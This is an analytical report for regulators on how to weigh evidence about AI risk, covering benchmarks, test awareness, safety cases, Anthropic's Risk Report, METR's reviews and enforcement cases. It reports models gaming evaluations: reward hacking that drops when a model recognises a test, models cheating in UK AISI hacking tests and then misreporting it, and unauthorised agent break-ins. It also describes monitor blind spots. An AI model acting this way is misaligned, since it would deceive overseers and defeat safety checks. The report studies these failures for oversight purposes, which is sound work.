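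### Whether test questions resemble real ones

Without an agreed list, developers tend to use benchmarks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The paper measured similarity by shared words and, separately, by a small language model's representation of meaning.

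The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Their similarity was 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries when measured by shared words, and 0.19 and 0.055 when measured by meaning.

The low similarity is a weaker criticism of the benchmarks than it seems, because queries about cooking, homework and computer code will have a low similarity to almost anything, including one another. More importantly, the benchmarks imitate people who are trying to cause harm, and most ordinary users aren't. The paper acknowledges that its comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. An official can conclude from this comparison that a clean AdvBench result is weak evidence about everyday use, but not that AdvBench is a poor imitation of attackers.

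Settling that would require a large public collection of real attacks. The paper identifies no such collection and describes building one as more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. But developers presumably have many real attacks in their own logs, and the AI Office could use an Article 91 request to ask a developer how its test questions compare with them.

Passing both AdvBench and HarmBench is also less reassuring than it might seem. On two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, and the paper concludes that the two together don't approximate real use.

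Coverage of hazards is uneven too. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) reviewed the available tests for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study gives its author's views, not the Commission's. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets but finds that many test only a narrow aspect of safety, and many rely on questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

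The EU code has four compulsory risks. In 2025, benchmarks for one of them, cyberattacks, were fairly mature, while benchmarks for two others, harmful manipulation and loss of control, were at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another AI model to hand over money. A developer that ran only this test could say it had tested for manipulation, but an official would learn little about whether the model could manipulate thousands of voters.

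Vanschoren recommends a cheap screening of all general-purpose models, followed by more expensive safety tests for the more capable ones and for those used in high-risk fields. The study gives medical diagnostics as an example of a high-risk field, so even a fairly weak model behind a drug-advice chatbot would probably get the full tests. Vanschoren also suggests updating the benchmarks about every six months, since fixed tests become obsolete as models improve. A coverage claim should therefore give the date of the list of tests as well as its length.

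### Models that recognise a test

A test can cover the right situation and still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions, but recognises 80% of the test questions as tests and answers all of those safely. A test of 1,000 questions will find about two failures instead of ten. A test of 10,000 will find about 20 instead of 100, so the larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more precise.

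Anthropic measured this effect in a model it had trained to behave badly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes the experiment, which Anthropic published in August. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly). The model then reward hacked at a high rate on a set of programming tasks called ImpossibleCode.

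When the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for reward hacking, the model hacked significantly less, often reasoning that the test was meant to check for restraint. The version without this training didn't change its behaviour significantly. A labelled test would therefore have made the bad model look more like the ordinary one, making it harder for a regulator to tell them apart.

Anthropic argues that its models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermines its assessments of how they behave. thezvi replies that it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case officials most need to detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

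Running more tests won't necessarily help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that uses the same strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested. Every test it recognises mainly shows that strategy, so ten kinds of test may provide little more information than one.

A developer can at least run the same tasks with and without signs that they are a test, and report the failure rate for each. If the model fails more often without the signs, the official should give more weight to that higher rate and treat it as a minimum, because the model may still have recognised some of the unlabelled tasks as tests.

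### Models that cheat on the task

A model can also take a shortcut, so that the test measures something other than what its designers intended. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of such shortcuts in its own hacking tests. Like Anthropic's, these tests ask a model to find hidden information in a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software to see if it would reveal the answer.

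AISI used another AI model as a monitor to review the full record of each run, including the written reasoning. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tried to cheat. The rates, each from 475 runs, were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, chance would be a poor explanation for the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but it could easily explain the gap between any two adjacent rates.

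AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 often wrote no reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of cheating in some models than in others, which would distort a ranking and may explain part of even the larger gap.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable substitute, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model wrote out the question of whether an action would be cheating and then took that action.

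Coverage claims are difficult because a run can count as completed without testing the intended ability. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 67 of its 475 runs. If it found an answer online during one of these, that run is evidence that it can search the internet, not that it can hack. Counting the run as a success errs on the side of caution when the ability is dangerous, as hacking is. But the same mistake would be harmful if the developer wanted to show that its model could reliably find security flaws in a hospital's software.

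People can correct for cheating by reading the transcripts. AISI reads them for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its reported results. But reading transcripts takes time, and AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that claims to have covered 475 tasks should also report how many runs involved attempted cheating, and whether it removed, repeated or rescored those runs.

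### Traffic that monitors and filters miss

Developers can avoid some of these problems by monitoring real use, but they rarely monitor all of it equally. thezvi quotes Anthropic on how it monitors its staff's use of its models. One monitor checks 25% of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might take an action with a significant effect. For other internal traffic that shows signs of an agent using tools, the sample is 0.2%.

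An average coverage figure would hide the difference between the two kinds of traffic. If an agent took ten harmful actions and the company decided independently whether to sample each one, the chance of sampling at least one would be 94% in the first kind of traffic and 2% in the second.

Staff may also never see a sampled action. Anthropic's monitors raise so many warnings that a second stage filters them, cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of the cases thezvi discusses, this stage also discarded most genuine warnings. Staff then read about 50 records a week. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of what the monitors don't cover. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

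The larger danger is traffic that the company has forgotten to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from the August Risk Report. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but many of their checks could not have stopped someone with bad intentions.

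The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, didn't include these platforms as a possible source of risk. The company was wrong about how a system was set up, as it was with the misconfigured outside test environment behind its break-ins. The filter could have caught every dangerous question in a benchmark and still missed all 133 million exchanges, so no test of the filter itself would have revealed the mistake.

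Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors were trying to get dangerous answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clear misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

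The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the company sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and has raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

The review supports Anthropic's view, but the 378 conversations are a weak point. According to a footnote in the Risk Report, someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and a role in these exercises would have given them what they needed. Their conversations would have looked like part of the job. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with misuse in up to about 34 of the 378. Staff had already read 92 conversations, and they could have removed that doubt with little effort by reading the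 other 348.

An official can look for gaps like this by asking for two counts from separate systems, one of the exchanges the company's servers handled and one of the exchanges the filter checked. Over those eleven months, the two counts would have differed by at least 133 million.

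## Safety cases, risk reports and independent reviews

An official could check whether the filter ran by comparing the server's count of exchanges with the filter's count. To decide whether the chatbot is safe enough to stay on sale, the official would also need to know how often the model fails, how many of those failures the filter blocks, and how many people use the chatbot. Developers often report such findings separately and leave the official to combine them. In a safety case, the developer combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

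### What a safety case adds to a list of results

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The drug-advice company might claim that fewer than five dangerous answers a day reach users. It could support this with three smaller claims: users ask 100,000 questions a day, the model answers 0.3% of them dangerously, and a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous answers. The model would then give 300 dangerous answers a day, of which three would reach users.

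Because the company has written out the multiplication, an official can find two faults that would be hard to see in a list of the three figures. The 0.3% comes from 3 failures in 1,000 questions, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.87%, or nearly nine dangerous answers a day after filtering. The argument also assumes that the filter works as well on the model's real mistakes as it did in the company's tests. If the model and the filter both depend on the same outdated list of drug interactions, the filter might block only half of the dangerous answers, and 150 a day would reach users.

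Britain has required offshore oil operators to submit safety cases to a regulator since the early 1990s, following an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. But a company can produce a safety case without thinking hard about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the safety case for a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

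OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. Given what happened with Nimrod, an official should probably ask who at OpenAI is responsible for looking for flaws in each case, and what happens when they find one.

### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

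Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a long public argument of this kind. According to The Next Web, the report was published on 14 August and has a coverage date of 15 July. One section concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It lists eight ways a model could misuse powerful access inside an organisation and make a catastrophe more likely, such as planting flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying its own weights to outside computers. The section focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

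Anthropic makes eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. The table lists the other seven and the main support for each. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of situations and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in particular ones.

| Claim | Main support |
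|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known misbehaviour came from models trying to complete their tasks, and Anthropic had seen no covert misconduct |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models with similar training showed none, and training or testing would probably have revealed it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same arguments, and the models' limited ability to carry out a catastrophe |
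| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need many attempts, and monitors would catch at least one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Less than a page of argument |
| 7. The eight pathways are sufficient | Anthropic's own effort to think of others |
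| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Hiding a backdoor is difficult, and few people would have a motive |

The case for low risk in Claims 2, 3 and 4 rests partly on Anthropic not having found certain kinds of misconduct. Claim 5 assumes that monitors would find it. All four therefore depend on Claim 1, because Anthropic would have found just as little if the models could hide what they were doing.

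A hypothetical example shows how much Claim 1 matters. Suppose Anthropic's checks never flag a sound model, but miss 5% of misaligned models that can't hide their misalignment and 90% of those that can. If misaligned models can never hide it, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 20. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide it, a clean result multiplies the odds by only 7.4, and if the chance is 50%, by only 2.1.

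Better checks of the same sort wouldn't help much. Even if they caught every misaligned model that couldn't hide its misalignment, the 7.4 would rise only to 11. Anthropic would strengthen its argument more by testing whether its models can deceive the monitors than by collecting more clean results.

The written argument also lets outsiders see which claim new evidence affects. Part of Claim 5 has four steps: a model intent on causing harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would happen in places that monitors cover, the monitors would catch at least one, and Anthropic would then prevent the harm. Anthropic found in September that one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during a real break-in, which weakens the third step.

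The report mostly uses words instead of probabilities, which makes such a chain hard to judge. If "likely" means 80% at each step, all four steps hold only 41% of the time. Each step would have to hold more than about 84% of the time for the conclusion to be more likely than not. A regulator could ask for a rough number at each step, even though no one can measure it precisely.

Anthropic acknowledges that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect and that it may have underestimated covert capabilities. It also hadn't reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test when it published the report.

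### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. It wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change seems to reflect lower confidence more than a finding that the models had become much more dangerous.

One of the arguments for Claim 3 is based on models that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Those models misbehaved in obvious ways, which Anthropic took as a sign that it would notice a model that became misaligned by accident. Anthropic wrote that it was less sure of this after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. An outside incident can therefore weaken a developer's argument even if the developer's own test results haven't changed.

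An official could reasonably ask Anthropic about the change of rating, but the change is a poor basis for an order. Neither rating comes with a number, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The official would learn more by comparing the February and August arguments to see which supporting claims Anthropic had weakened or dropped.

### METR's reviews, October 2025 to May 2026

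METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments repeatedly, starting with a practice report about Claude Opus 4. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with reviews by its own Stress-Testing Team and by METR.

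METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR read the unredacted report, the unredacted draft of the internal review and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It interviewed key employees and had Anthropic answer a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on. It also asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

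METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It argued that a model might act on a bad goal without writing it down, especially if training had put pressure on what it wrote. METR also found too little information to support Anthropic's view that the model would have difficulty underperforming on purpose. These objections apply to much the same part of the argument as Claim 1 in the August 2026 report, so METR had told Anthropic about the weak point nearly ten months before that report.

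The review also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, a few of them new. A regulator that receives only the final documents won't see which claims the developer had to revise, so it should ask for the earlier drafts.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) says it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with other nonpublic evidence. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might recognise them as tests. The tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR thought they might have missed more. It also judged several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

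METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about a released model, but an official deciding whether to allow the release wouldn't have had it, and no such record would exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

METR then reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on whether AI might dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was low. METR had also seen a supplementary document with an internal review, some results of monitoring for faster research, and the questions from a staff survey. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response, even though METR had no power to order a revision.

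### What the withheld examples changed

METR published its review of the August misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review but didn't, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

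An official who saw only that both organisations had written "low" could easily miss this disagreement. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve. But if the risk is low because the models have limited ability, every more capable model weakens the argument for that rating, and the official should ask for a new assessment before each one goes into use.

Jurkovic and colleagues also reported that examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is more serious than a lack of detail, because the missing examples reflected badly on the monitoring. Suppose a public report described ten incidents, eight of which monitors had caught. If the private version added five that the monitors had missed, the share caught would fall from 80% to 53%. Readers of the public report would be too optimistic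 about the monitoring even though the report contained no false statements.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, which could, for instance, show an attacker how to get past a monitor. But readers of the review know only that they should trust the monitoring less, not how much less. The EU's AI Office could find out, since the code entitles it to a Model Report without such redactions. It should probably start with the passages that a developer has cut from the public version.

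In 2025, METR judged that only the redactions about training scale and differences between models were material to its assessment, and it agreed with those redactions. That judgment is not a reason to trust the redactions in later reports, because each report contains different evidence and can have different information removed.

### The redacted evidence on faster research

On 5 November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

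The first document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report's section on AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of progress.

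Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. That is only 0.03 below the threshold, a gap too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty, so a public reader would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own evidence indicated.

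The second document asked how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny reports that in METR's main analysis, a combined benchmark score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the METR team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

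In informal polls, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

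The redactions probably weaken the estimate of speed less than the explanation for it. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, a range nearly as wide as the one from the benchmark scores, which the public can read about. The redactions probably matter more for the 80%, because Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations. An official who wanted to regulate AI's role in research would need that evidence.

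The standard for removing text seems to have shifted since the pilot. Anthropic (2025) said it had cut commercially sensitive information only where the public benefit of publishing it didn't justify the exposure, and it asked METR to comment on whether it had struck the right balance. METR's report on rogue deployments at four companies, published between the pilot and Anthropic (2025), also had little redacted. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

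Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the missing evidence. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted assessment or the omitted information. White accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

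Anthropic's concern is hard to dismiss here, because a safety regulator may itself want to keep the method for speeding up AI research from spreading. But the concern is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a few officials bound by confidentiality, as companies do with drug formulas.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, a power it had over the October review, but it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators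 other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope matters as much as the right to publish. For example, METR's summer investigation could not assess OpenAI's planned fixes because they were outside its agreed scope.

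"Independently reviewed" could describe either the 20 October review, which was based on one document, or a review based on eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. Grading the level of assurance would show the difference. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. These range from audits of a particular system over a limited time to continuous verification that should withstand attempts to deceive the auditor.

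A regulator could use such levels to match the review to the decision. Reading the safety case might be enough for an official who only wants to know which documents to request. Before relying on a developer's argument for keeping a potentially catastrophic model in use, the official should want auditors to have chosen their own samples and checked the records against the company's systems.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this. She argues that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that can be cleanly verified, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can debate it. Her point applies to Anthropic's "low" rating. An auditor can check whether a filter ran on all 133 million exchanges,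 but can't verify the rating in the same way, however high the assurance level. The auditor can only give a second opinion, and others need the evidence to judge that opinion.

### Whether invited assessors can do a regulator's job

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR staff who deal with Anthropic.

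Outside assessors do seem to lack a bank supervisor's authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and a supervisor who finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it. METR had to accept the redactions in November, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. A developer that dislikes its assessors' findings could invite different assessors the next year. Assessors who know this may soften their criticism without being asked.

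The record so far gives some reason to doubt that METR has done so. It has publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning in every review described here, and it disclosed the redactions prominently. It also doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, which should help with staffing too. But six reviewers who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its problems as the company does, and nobody could detect that from their published reports.

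The best argument for these assessors is that they see evidence no government agency is known to have examined. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research reported similar results at OpenAI. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was assembling transcripts for METR. Governments would have learned none of this if they had refused to consider evidence from invited assessors.

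So officials should use such reviews to justify opening inquiries and to identify which records to demand. METR's two findings about withheld evidence are specific enough for the AI Office to request the omitted monitoring examples and the unredacted November assessment from Anthropic under Article 91, if it considers them necessary for judging compliance. The British committee asked for the unredacted assessment and had to accept a refusal.

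An official shouldn't treat a favourable review as clearance as long as the developer chooses the assessor, sets the scope and decides what the public can read. A law could keep the same assessors but let the regulator approve them, stop the developer from dismissing them without cause, and entitle the regulator to their full report on the day the developer receives it.

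## Evidence on which agencies have acted

Agencies have had no right to an assessor's full report, so they have had to build their cases from advertisements, a company's own logs, test results that someone else had published, and a news report about a car driving past a school bus. Which evidence was enough depended mostly on what the agency had to prove.

### A claimed error rate in Texas hospitals

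Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, using "hallucination" to mean an incorrect or misleading output. Texas law bans false, misleading or deceptive statements to customers, so the legal question was whether the figure was true and how hospitals would have understood it.

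The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced in a press release on the settlement that investigators had found Pieces' metrics "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. The announcement gives no error count, sample size or corrected rate, so an outsider can't tell whether the true rate was 2 or 200 per 100,000. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate in a statement to The HIPAA Journal, reported in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*.

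A rate this low is much easier to disprove than to prove. If each summary counts as one trial, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support its claim at 95% confidence. An investigator who checked 10,000 random summaries and found two severe hallucinations could practically rule the claim out, because at a rate of 1 per 100,000, only about 0.5% of such samples would contain two or more.

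But both calculations depend on definitions. If the 100,000 were sentences, and a typical summary had 20 of them, the advertised rate would be one severe hallucination per 5,000 summaries. Pieces also counted only severe errors. It said it had classified errors with an independently developed system, and that the industry had no common one. Two honest reviewers could therefore read the same summaries and report different rates. Examples of the errors Pieces had classified as minor would have helped to show how it distinguished them from severe ones.

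The settlement imposed no financial penalty. For five years, Pieces must clearly disclose what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, and tell customers about known risks. These terms are mild for a product used on hospital patients, but they address the ambiguity, and a hospital that knows a metric's definition can check the advertised figure against its own records.

### An accuracy figure from the wrong kind of text

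The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had better evidence against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online with their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, and Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic text.

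Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also tested the model on that kind of text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The 98.3% figure may have been a sound measurement, but it didn't cover the kind of writing for which Workado mainly promoted the tool.

The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no adequate evidence for it at the time. To prove the second part, the agency doesn't need to know the tool's true accuracy rate. Workado hadn't tested the tool on the kind of text its customers submitted, and that alone would probably have been enough to prove it. The students' results strengthened the case by showing that the claim was also badly wrong.

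The FTC was less careful with its own figures. Its FTC press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. Accuracy also counts how often it recognised human writing. If half the test texts were human-written, and both figures came from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human-written ones correctly:

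(53.2% + 95.8%) / 2 = 74.5%

The FTC compared the tool's ability to catch AI-written text to a coin toss. But a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing, while this model would have flagged about 4%. The FTC warns in its complaint that a detector's mistake could get a student falsely accused of cheating, but it doesn't give the share of human writing that the tool flags, which an official needs to judge that danger.

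Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts 20 years and contains no fine. It requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work, and to keep:

- the test protocols, and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics
- the test data, where it came from and how it was processed
- records of the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
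- the reasons why the test data suits the expected uses
- all statistical analyses, including preliminary ones
- any evidence that contradicts the claim, including customers' complaints

An official could use nearly the same list to check any developer's failure rate. The fourth item would have exposed Workado's mistake, because nobody could have explained why research abstracts were a good test for marketing copy.

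The public won't necessarily see these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the company's website. The final order has no such section, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the conduct.

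### Rite Aid's unresolved alerts

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some of its stores and told employees not to reveal this to customers. It made no accuracy claim that the FTC could compare with test results, so the FTC argued that the practice was unfair rather than deceptive. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking an earlier data security order, a separate charge with its own evidence.

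Rite Aid's system compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people in the database, employees were instructed to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

The FTC (2023) relied on Rite Aid's records from December 2019 to July 2020 and never stated in its complaint what share of the alerts were wrong. Employees had marked thousands of alerts as bad matches. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person at a distant store that one person could hardly have caused both. During one five-day period, a single database entry set off over 900 alerts in more than 130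 stores.

Investigators could use the records to find likely errors without knowing who had walked into each store. A regulator could search AI agents' logs for contradictions in the same way, such as an agent's report that it passed a test it had never run.

The FTC couldn't calculate an error rate because employees hadn't recorded outcomes for about two-thirds of the alerts. Suppose a system produces 3,000 alerts and employees record outcomes for 1,000, of which 600 are bad matches. The error rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all the other alerts were correct, to 87%, if they were all wrong. The 60% rate among recorded alerts isn't a reliable estimate either, because employees might record outcomes mainly when something has gone wrong.

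The FTC made the missing error rate part of its case, alleging that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy before introducing it, during the pilot or afterwards. Rite Aid hadn't asked its first supplier for test results either, and that supplier's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy. A company facing such a charge can't defend itself by saying that nobody counted the errors. Unfairness law can therefore partly penalise a company for choosing not to search for failures, though the agency still has to show that people were hurt or likely to be.

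The other records showed thousands of wrong alerts on employees' phones but little about what happened to the shoppers, so the FTC also used individual cases. In one store, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. In another, employees called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

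The weakest evidence concerned race. The FTC had no error rates by race, so it used the system's confidence scores. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This suggests that the system made more mistakes about Black and Asian shoppers, but those stores might also have had worse cameras or lighting. A test using the same cameras and photographs of known people could have distinguished between the two explanations.

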